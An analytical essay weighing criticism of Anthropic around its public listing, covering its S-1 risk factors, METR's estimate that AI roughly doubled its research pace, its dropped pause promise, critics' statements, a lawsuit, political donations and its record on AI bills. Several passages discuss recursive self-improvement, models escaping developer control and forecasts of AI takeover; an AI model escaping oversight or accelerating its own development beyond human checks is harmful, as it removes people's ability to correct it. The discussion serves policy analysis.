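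Securities law gives a company strong reasons to write such passages. Investors who buy in an IPO can sue if the prospectus leaves out something important, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The legal protection for forecasts that public companies rely on in later reports doesn't apply to an IPO. Anthropic's lawyers would therefore have wanted to include even remote risks.

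The law on risk disclosure covers harm to investors, not to humanity. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a warning that Anthropic's models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Anthropic lists safety incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation and business as possible consequences. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing lists the end of humanity alongside risks involving the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's reputation.

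The length of a company's risk warnings mostly shows how careful its lawyers were, but some reporters took the length of Anthropic's as a sign of how dangerous the company is. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors, against 38 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's. The same comparison gives 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a maker of quantum computers that nobody accuses of endangering humanity.

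Statements the founders were not legally required to make are better evidence of what they believe. In 2023 Amodei signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. A year later, the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that Amodei changed the subject. According to Soares, the closest Amodei came to an answer was saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

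A figure far below 25% would still support this part of the charge. No regulator would license a power station with a 1% chance of killing everyone. Anthropic's critics can't derive a probability from the S-1, but they did not make up the danger.

### How AI could speed up its own development

Normally, human researchers think of ways to improve a model, test them on large numbers of computer chips, and train the next model with whatever works. When AI does part of this research, each better model helps produce its successor sooner. In full recursive self-improvement, AI would do all of the research.

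Better models make research faster, but each new discovery takes more work as the easy ones run out. Progress keeps accelerating only if the gain in speed outweighs the added difficulty. Otherwise it settles at a new pace or slows down again.

Acceleration is dangerous mainly because it leaves people less time. Researchers who now have months to find a fault in one model before training the next might have weeks, and the later models would be better at hiding faults. AI can speed up safety research too, but a company has to choose to use it for that, and some safety work requires watching a model over a long period. The first company to achieve this acceleration might also gain a huge advantage over everyone else, including governments.

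### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, a nonprofit evaluator, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

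METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score.

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks, compared with before | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
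| Growth in the index score, compared with before | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same growth with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

A pace of 2 means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this. It was less sure about the 80%, and thought that other causes had probably played a larger part at the end of 2025.

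Of the published figures, the drop to 1.4 when METR included other developers is the best reason for caution. METR said the drop could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make the later acceleration look bigger than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which real research often lacks.

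Readers also have to take a lot on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other AI developers move faster, which is a good reason if the concern about speed is right. But METR added that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't assume that it would have convinced them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project judged the pace to have roughly doubled.

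For the rate of progress to double while computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast as before, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. In her account, progress comes from more computing power and better methods, and their growth rates add up. If each used to supply half of the total, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If methods used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

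Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so thinking three times as fast wouldn't triple their discoveries. Cotra uses a simple model in which discoveries grow with the square root of research labour, so tripling them takes nine times as much labour. After allowing for uncertainty and for good ideas getting harder to find, she guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Some of those researchers informally estimate twelve times.

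That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. METR had itself criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey about AI's usefulness. METR cited the small sample and its own earlier research on how unreliable such answers are.

The report changed several forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's 80% to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, the most bullish of them gave even odds that it would take until 2029 or later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, has called for a pause and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.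 The article also covers the many sceptics.

I put more weight on METR's estimate than on these forecasts. The estimate rests on unusual access to one company over one year, while the forecasts will hold only if that year's trend keeps compounding through stages of research that nobody has automated yet. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, a redaction that Mowshowitz (2026) regretted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

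The report also doesn't show that Anthropic makes the world more dangerous than it would otherwise be. METR measured how fast Anthropic was moving, but didn't do the same for OpenAI or Google. If those companies are accelerating just as much, the world would still face most of the danger without Anthropic. If Anthropic is ahead, it is making the danger arrive sooner, and its usual argument that others would do the same anyway becomes weaker.

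In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR had seen the private version of the risk report and much other internal data. So, at least where AI research is concerned, the gamble is mostly on future models.

### What Anthropic still promises

In its original safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model was becoming too dangerous for the company's safeguards, it would stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards were strong enough. The promise didn't depend on what competitors did. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026.

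Anthropic's explanation was much like its reason for building advanced AI at all. It argued that if careful developers stopped and others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and those who had stopped would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time magazine that it wouldn't have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training models. The company also thought that some of the strongest safeguards, such as security that could withstand a hostile state, were probably impossible for any company without government help.

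Withdrawing a promise openly is in some ways better than breaking it later. But the old promise was valuable because it would have been expensive to keep, and Anthropic gave it up as AI was getting close to the abilities the promise was meant for. The February version kept a much narrower promise to hold back if Anthropic was clearly in the lead and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic itself would judge whether both conditions had been met.

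Anthropic's remaining duty is mostly to assess risks and explain them. It publishes regular risk reports, lets outside reviewers see fuller versions, and sets thresholds that call for greater caution. Cotra describes one threshold from the July 2026 version. Anthropic reaches it when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it.

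The way Anthropic handled that number doesn't inspire confidence. In the public risk report of August, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa found that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, it said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR now thinks it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

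It was the second time that METR had found fault with such a report. In its May review of the February report, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was low. One objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research well before it could do all of the research itself. Six months later, METR found signs of such a speedup. To Anthropic's credit, it had again let METR review its report and publish its objections.

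Crossing the threshold probably won't stop any work by itself, because Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone, but the company can still choose to pause. At the opening bell on listing day, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models, and said that Anthropic would not give in to business or political pressure. Eleven days later, he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

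That decision costs the company sales, so it is better evidence of good faith than anything in the policy, but it only partly addresses METR's findings. Anthropic's researchers work with internal models that are ahead of the public ones, and pausing general release doesn't stop them from using those models to build the next ones. It may even free computing power for that work. To slow the loop METR described, Anthropic would have to limit what it does internally.

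### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is three sentences long. The signatories say that Anthropic "races" to be first with self-improving AI while warning that such systems might escape human control and concentrate too much power among a few. They accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public after it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that suits it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its attempt to "amass power in the name of the greater good".

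The Center for AI Safety announced that it had "joined" a coalition in signing the statement, which understates its role. Its own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), says that the center led the statement, and the website lists the center's email addresses for questions. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

The signatories are an unusual mixture. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Harvard law professors Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. The leaders of PauseAI, who want to halt the development of advanced AI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build it as fast as possible. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, the head of the Authors Guild and a former prime minister of Nepal also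 signed. A few signatories have commercial interests, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Elon Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company.

Such a broad list of signatories shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the company's technology is. Verdon and the PauseAI leaders can't both be asking Anthropic to slow down. Someone who wants faster AI can sign because he thinks Anthropic uses talk of safety to get rules that hamper its rivals. The statement doesn't demand a pause, a law or a boycott, which might have divided them.

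*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the center's evidence. The center says that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The lobbying charge depends on Anthropic's record with particular laws.

The point about investors is strong because Anthropic was asking them to fund the activity it wanted the world to restrain, although a company can honestly call something both dangerous and profitable. The point about the pause is also correct, except for the word "quietly", since Anthropic published the new policy and a founder defended it in a national magazine. The word "races" is harder to judge, because METR found that Anthropic was going fast but not whether it was reluctant to.

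Later that month, an Anthropic spokesperson answered critics by repeating the company's "race to the top" argument to Fortune and saying that the company remained true to its vision. This explains why Anthropic wants to succeed, but doesn't address why it had to drop the pause commitment or whether its research is accelerating too quickly.

The signatories and the Guardrails Alliance reach a similar verdict for different reasons. In October the Alliance accused the founders of risking everyone's future to get rich. The signatories' statement doesn't mention the founders' wealth. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which is almost the opposite of greed. People who are only after money can be bought off or fined, but those who believe the world is safer with them in the lead have a reason to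 keep going regardless of the consequences, and may feel justified in keeping power that would alarm them in anyone else's hands.

This version of the charge is harder for Anthropic to answer. The founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares is some evidence against greed, but none against overconfidence. If anything, a founder who gives away a fortune may feel more certain of his good intentions. Overconfidence also fits the known facts better than greed does, including the founders' early warnings and their nearly equal division of the shares.

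### The break with former allies

Anthropic could once have expected people who worry about AI safety to defend it. Its founders left OpenAI largely because they thought it didn't take safety seriously enough, and most of Anthropic's early employees came from the safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and treats AI as one of the most neglected dangers.

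In her Fortune article of 28 November, Nolan wrote that some prominent members of that community had turned against the company before the listing. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI who now helps set safety standards for AI companies, told her that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters on listing day wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September had made news around the world, spoke to them.

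Adler's remark is second-hand, and it doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic is the most careless company. If the greatest danger comes from whoever automates AI research first, a careful leader can be more dangerous than a careless company a year behind it. Anthropic's success has made this a serious possibility. In its early years, safety researchers could see it as a small counterweight to OpenAI. It now has more than 5,000 employees, and David Sacks, an investor who favours rapid AI development, argues that it is racing towards self-improving AI faster than anyone.

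Three former employees and two other people who know the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its original safety culture as it grew. Five people are too few to represent a company of 5,000, and former employees are more likely than others to be unhappy. But growth on that scale nearly always changes a company, and many recent recruits must have joined for the ordinary reasons people join a successful company.

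Other critics haven't broken with Anthropic completely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. He thought that opinions of Anthropic depend on how hard people expect AI safety to be. Anthropic has a decent chance if safety mainly takes competence and good intentions, but if it takes discoveries that nobody is close to making, even the most careful developer is heading for disaster.

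### Taking risks for people who did not agree

Anthropic's critics object that it has gambled with other people's lives, and that those people cannot opt out. Bryce Rogers, one of the protesters at Nasdaq, told Hendrix that he had spent years planning the next chapters of his life while "oligarchs" negotiated with the publisher. He wanted people to be able to "reclaim authorship of our future".

Anthropic replies that it didn't create the risk alone and can't remove it by leaving. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe would be 10% if Anthropic stopped and 8% if it carried on. Carrying on would then make everyone safer, and most people would probably agree to it if asked. If the figures were reversed, Anthropic would be exposing eight billion people to extra danger for no good reason. Nobody knows the real figures, and it should worry people that Anthropic makes the estimate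 itself while its founders and staff own shares whose value depends on the answer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues described a related problem they called the unilateralist's curse. When several groups can each start something dangerous, the one that most underestimates the danger tends to go first, even if all the others judge it correctly. A group at the front should therefore suspect that it has been too optimistic. Anthropic can say that others had already started the race to build advanced AI, but that excuse is weaker for automated AI research if METR's findings mean that Anthropic is among the first to achieve it.

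Medicine's emergency exception to consent doesn't fit Anthropic's case. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without permission because waiting for it could kill them, but the exception covers only patients whom the surgeon can't ask. Most of humanity can answer, and many countries have legislatures that can speak for their people. Anthropic has gone some way towards asking by calling for binding rules and a slowdown, but it has kept developing AI while it waits for an answer.

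Consent is a problem for the critics too, because nobody would ask people with incurable diseases to consent to a pause, and some of them might want AI research to go faster. Most people think it is worse to impose a deadly risk on others than to withhold a possible cure from them, and a delay of a few years is easier to reverse than extinction. Both points favour the critics, though they wouldn't justify stopping for ever.

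Soares isn't sure whether it is right to build a deadly technology because others would build it less safely, but he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything they can "to *change the circumstances*". By this more practical test, Anthropic has done more than most of its competitors. It has asked for a slowdown, let METR see its internal data and paused some releases. But it hasn't done everything it could, because it could still limit the automation of its own research.

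People also need information to agree to anything. Anthropic's fear of helping its rivals is reasonable, but it removed so much of the evidence from METR's report that the public can't check the conclusion. Mowshowitz backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. That would be a good compromise, since elected representatives could judge the evidence without handing it to other developers.

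### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November, the consumer advocacy organisation Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

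The suit avoids the main weakness of the campaign against the listing, which is that if Anthropic alone had to stop, it could fairly say that its competitors would create the same danger. A win for the plaintiffs would require all the leading American developers to stop together. The strongest remaining objection would then be that developers in China, who are some months behind, could continue.

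The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Under the California law, private parties seeking a court order must show that they have already lost money or property. A nonprofit can sometimes meet this test by showing that it had to spend staff time countering the practice, as the state's supreme court decided in 2023. It would then have to persuade a judge that developing a model is unfair even though the feared catastrophe hasn't happened. California judges can also decline cases that would require them to settle complicated policy questions that belong to lawmakers, such as whether to halt the AI industry.

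The leaders' warnings will help the plaintiffs, because a court can generally use a company's own statements against it. The S-1 is less useful than it looks, since Anthropic worded its most dramatic sentence as a concern that people had raised. Amodei's essays and his signature on the 2023 statement show more clearly that he thinks AI is dangerous, but the plaintiffs also have to show that the companies are treating the public unfairly by building it.

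The court had apparently not ruled on anything important by early December, and the companies were free to continue. The plaintiffs will probably not get the order they want, but if a judge lets the case go forward, they could demand internal documents from all five companies. These might include some of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, though the judge would probably keep it confidential.

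## Anthropic's political money and its record on AI laws

Anthropic and Dario Amodei gave at least $41 million in 2026 to a political network that wants stricter AI rules. Anthropic has supported binding AI laws, but it has also tried at least twice to limit a government's power to intervene before a disaster.

### What the AI groups spent in 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) took this total from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. It is about 2% of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on all House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). Post-election filings may raise both totals.

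| Group | Money raised | Spent on the Bores primary | Known money from Anthropic or Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $140 million by October | More than $8.1 million against him | None |
| Public First Action and its super PACs | More than $80 million by 30 June | About $15 million for him | $41 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | About $5 million at its launch | $250,000 for him | None |

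Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election, so about $120 million of what it raised was gone. All the AI super PACs together spent far less than that on particular seats. The $25 million that Greg Brockman withdrew may account for part of the difference, and staff, state races and general advertising probably account for more. Outsiders can't trace all of the money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises a finding by the news site The Intercept that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

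The June primary in New York was the most expensive race, and the only one known in which the Guardrails Alliance and the Public First network supported the same candidate. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two big networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, or 42% of their primary spending. Stan's figures, which add up to slightly more, show that the side in favour of regulation outspent its opponents by nearly two to one. Bores still lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

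Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the campaign against regulation. But most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, so the results probably had more to do with a good year for Democrats than with AI policy.

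The 2026 election results only weakly support the accusers' prediction that AI wealth would shape the rules for AI. Even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. But donations can also bring influence without changing who wins. For example, a donation in a safe seat can buy goodwill with someone who is certain to be in Congress.

### Where Anthropic's money went

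Anthropic gave Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. This type of nonprofit can campaign on issues, and to a limited extent in elections, without naming its donors. Axios (2026) reported that Public First Action has ties to three super PACs, which support candidates of both parties. *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, an Axios report from June 2026, implies that Anthropic's first gift was at most a quarter of what the group had raised by then.

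When Anthropic (2026) announced the second gift, it said Public First Action could not use either donation to influence the election of any candidate. Its February announcement of the first gift, *Anthropic is donating $20 million to Public First Action*, doesn't mention this restriction. Press reports at the time, including Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), treated the first gift as election money.

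If Public First Action kept to the restriction, Anthropic did not pay for advertisements supporting Bores, but its gifts could still have helped him indirectly. When one donor pays for public education, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. The gifts may also raise the group's limit on election spending, because a 501(c)(4) isn't allowed to make elections its main activity. By the usual rule of thumb, a group that spends $40 million on education can spend nearly $40 million on candidates without endangering its tax status.

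Amodei's own $1 million went to a super PAC, which can spend it on elections. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported the donation in July. Sledge reported that it went to the Public First network, but it is unclear which of the network's three super PACs received it. The donation was about 0.005% of the value of Amodei's remaining shares at the offering price, so he could easily give far more.

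### The attack from the right

Conservatives feared that the listing would enrich their opponents. The day before trading began, the New York Post's *Republicans fret Anthropic IPO will enrich ‘evil’ far-left donors* (Schultz and Christenson, 2026) quoted a Republican source who compared Anthropic's employees to "200 George Soroses", after the billionaire who funds liberal causes. It also reported that the listing would net each founder nearly $18 billion. That is close to what each founder's shares were worth, but each received only about $280 million in cash.

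In *Anthropic’s historic IPO will flood billions to Dems*, an opinion piece for the same paper, Moynihan (2026) predicted the largest windfall ever for far-left causes. She pointed to the founders' pledge and their links with effective altruism. She also cited a claim by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, that 99.8% of political donations by Anthropic's board, founders and employees had gone to Democrats.

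Most of the money probably did go to Democrats, as donations from San Francisco technology workers usually do, but the exact percentage is doubtful. If Amodei's $1 million counted as support for neither party, it would fit within the remaining 0.2% only if Anthropic's people had given at least $500 million in total. The analysis must therefore have excluded his gift or counted it as Democratic, which would be fair only if he gave to the network's Democratic arm. Public First also has a Republican arm, and Futurism reported in February that the group would support Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee.

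The founders' pledge is also a poor guide to what they will spend on politics. American charities can't legally support candidates, so money given to them can't pay for Democratic campaigns, but it can pay for running elections or for research groups that argue for AI regulation. Moynihan's best example is the $350 million that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan put into the 2020 election cycle, which she says largely helped Democrats. Effective altruists have mostly given to global health, animal welfare and AI safety, and it is hard to see global health work such as providing mosquito nets as far-left.

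The shares outside the pledge give people who worry about rich donors more reason for concern. Employees other than the founders held about $270 billion of stock at the end of the first day. If they spent 1% of it on politics, that would be $2.7 billion, or nearly three-quarters of all outside spending on the 2026 congressional races. The Republicans' fear is therefore much like that of the campaigners outside Nasdaq, though the two groups expect different people to benefit. So far, the biggest donors have favored Republicans, with Semblen attributing $849 million from the 25 largest to the Republican side and $173 million to the Democratic side.

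### The California bills

Anthropic's donations show which side it supports in general. Its work on particular bills is better evidence of how much regulation it will accept.

| Law or bill | What it would require of Anthropic | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 version | Write a safety plan, be able to shut models down, face state lawsuits before any harm | Would support it only with major changes |
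| SB 1047, final version | Similar duties, with much less enforcement before harm | Benefits probably outweigh costs |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Endorsed it |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill (October 2026) | Undergo outside evaluation, obey a court order blocking a dangerous model | Wrote it, then promised to revise it |
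| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Undergo evaluation by outsiders who must meet federal requirements | Circulated its own draft instead |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Get government approval before releasing an advanced model | No known position |
| SAFE AI Act (2026 discussion draft) | Admit government evaluators, accept liability for models' unintended actions | No known position |

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. In July 2024, Anthropic asked California's legislators to drop a planned oversight body and most enforcement before any harm had occurred. It wanted the state to hold developers liable if a catastrophe happened and their precautions had been poor. The legislators made many of the changes, and in August Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the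 bill in September. Lansing describes Anthropic as having opposed the bill, which matches the company's position in July much better than its position in August.

The changes mattered because a company that helps cause a global disaster may not survive to pay damages. Enforcement before any disaster would have constrained Anthropic more, and it was the part Anthropic most wanted to remove.

Amodei defended this record in December in a post on X, which appears in Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He wrote that he had worked on SB 1047 for hours a day over several weeks and had drafted most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. He thought the original bill had no chance unless at least one large AI company would stay neutral, and Anthropic was still small. The large companies rejected even the amended version. He also said that an investor had made extreme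 threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill completely.

The veto fits Amodei's reading of the politics, but the concessions didn't save the bill, and nobody can say whether a stronger one would have done worse.

SB 53 required much less of Anthropic. The company already published a safety framework and reports on its models, so the law mostly meant it had to continue. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Developers also write their own frameworks and can change them, so the law didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Anthropic did this in February, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

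Amodei says that Anthropic wrote a stronger draft of SB 53 and that the bill's author had to weaken it to keep another large company from opposing the bill. He presents SB 53 as a first step that made it possible to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He thinks Anthropic was crucial to an Illinois law that he calls the strongest in the country. If he is right, Anthropic's role in the Illinois law is much better evidence of its intentions than SB 53 is.

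### The draft bill for Congress

In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, Anthropic went beyond transparency and proposed that governments should be able to verify AI companies' safety claims, fine the companies, and slow or block the release of models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. Amodei says Anthropic was the first large AI company to support such powers and that nobody had pressured it to do so.

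In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had privately shown to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

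Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) points out that the draft's language resembles California's AI laws, so Anthropic didn't invent the 50-person threshold, which Lansing thought needed no comment. The bigger problem is that Anthropic's draft used the threshold to limit when the government could act, while SB 53 uses such a threshold to define the risks a company must plan for. The word "imminent" makes that limit much stricter, since people may not recognise a dangerous model until it is too late.

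*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) identifies several other weaknesses in the draft. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and the judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the outside evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

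The evaluators could certify themselves, and the developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expected evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, without letting the Commerce Department write stricter standards later. Hashim did think some parts of the draft, such as the rules on security and automated AI research, were better than the FRONTIER Act.

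Anthropic soon agreed to rewrite part of the draft, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the text covered only some of what Anthropic wanted, and that the company was still working out whether Amodei's newer ideas about slowing AI development could be put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company which offers such a text as a template must be roughly content with it.

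Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes in his December post. He agreed that the section overriding state laws was too broad, and said he hadn't read the draft because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a bill. That may be true, but some congressional offices had asked for legal text and could have copied it into a bill.

Anthropic's position on state laws has also shifted. In February it opposed overriding them unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. The October draft would have overridden them in exchange for safeguards that many safety advocates considered too weak. The laws it would have replaced included Illinois's SB 315, apparently the law Amodei now counts among Anthropic's achievements. In December he said federal rules should mainly set a minimum, which would let states go further.

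### Why Anthropic wanted a judge involved

Amodei still defends making the government go to court. He argues that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because nobody forces it to follow a rigorous process, while an agency that has to justify its decisions will be more careful.

This is a good argument for letting judges review the agency's decisions, but American agencies already face such review and can still act without first winning a lawsuit. The Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a drug, and the manufacturer can then appeal to a court. In an emergency, letting the agency decide first would keep a dangerous model off the market during the legal dispute. Under Anthropic's draft, customers could keep using it until the judge ruled.

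Anthropic may also have wanted a judge because it feared being singled out by the government. It warned investors in the S-1 that its views on AI safety could lead to its being "disproportionately or selectively targeted", a phrase that Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes from Axios. The possible consequences it listed included investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and employees' visa applications. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, notes that the filing doesn't name President Trump, who had attacked Amodei in a social media post in September.

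A warning like this is partly a legal precaution, but Anthropic had real disputes to report. It was fighting the Pentagon in court over being labeled a supply chain risk, and it faced a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. It also warned that the Commerce Department might bring back export controls on its models. Under the draft bill, the same department would have decided when to seek a block, so Anthropic had good reason to want a judge to rule before any block took effect.

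Hashim thought this fear had shaped the draft, and it explains the court requirement better than greed does. The requirement would protect Anthropic from a vindictive president, but it would also make it harder for a competent regulator to stop a careless developer. Congress could deal with both problems by letting the department halt a release for a few weeks while a judge considers the case.

### Whether Anthropic wants to be bound

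In Anthropic's favour, it has paid $40 million to promote regulation and made enemies in the government. Amodei says that officials' hostility is partly a response to the company's work on state laws. Anthropic also told investors that regulators could use its disclosures to impose tougher requirements on it than on less open competitors. If Anthropic had wanted only to be left alone, it could have joined Leading the Future, whose donors include the president of its main rival.

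Critics can answer that Anthropic wants rules that it can meet and its rivals can't. The usual version of this theory is that big companies welcome expensive rules because small ones can't afford them. Amodei wrote that he had studied the economics of this problem, known as regulatory capture, and thought it made almost no sense as an argument against AI regulation. He has a point about small companies, because laws like SB 53 impose their main duties only on developers with very large models and more than $500 million in annual revenue. Large rivals such as OpenAI, Google and Meta can easily afford to comply.

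The theory fits Anthropic's positions on foreign policy better. Anthropic wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and action against "distillation attacks", in which competitors train their own models on another company's outputs. These measures would mostly hurt Chinese developers while protecting Anthropic's business. There are also serious security arguments for them, but Anthropic gives up very little by supporting them.

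A more convincing criticism of Anthropic's domestic record is that it favours rules close to its existing practices and resists giving officials much discretion. SB 53 matched what the company already did. On SB 1047 and in its own federal draft, Anthropic tried to restrict officials' power to intervene before harm occurs. A company acting in good faith would do the same if it trusted its own judgement more than the government's, and the MisAnthropic Statement's signatories accuse Anthropic of that kind of self-confidence.

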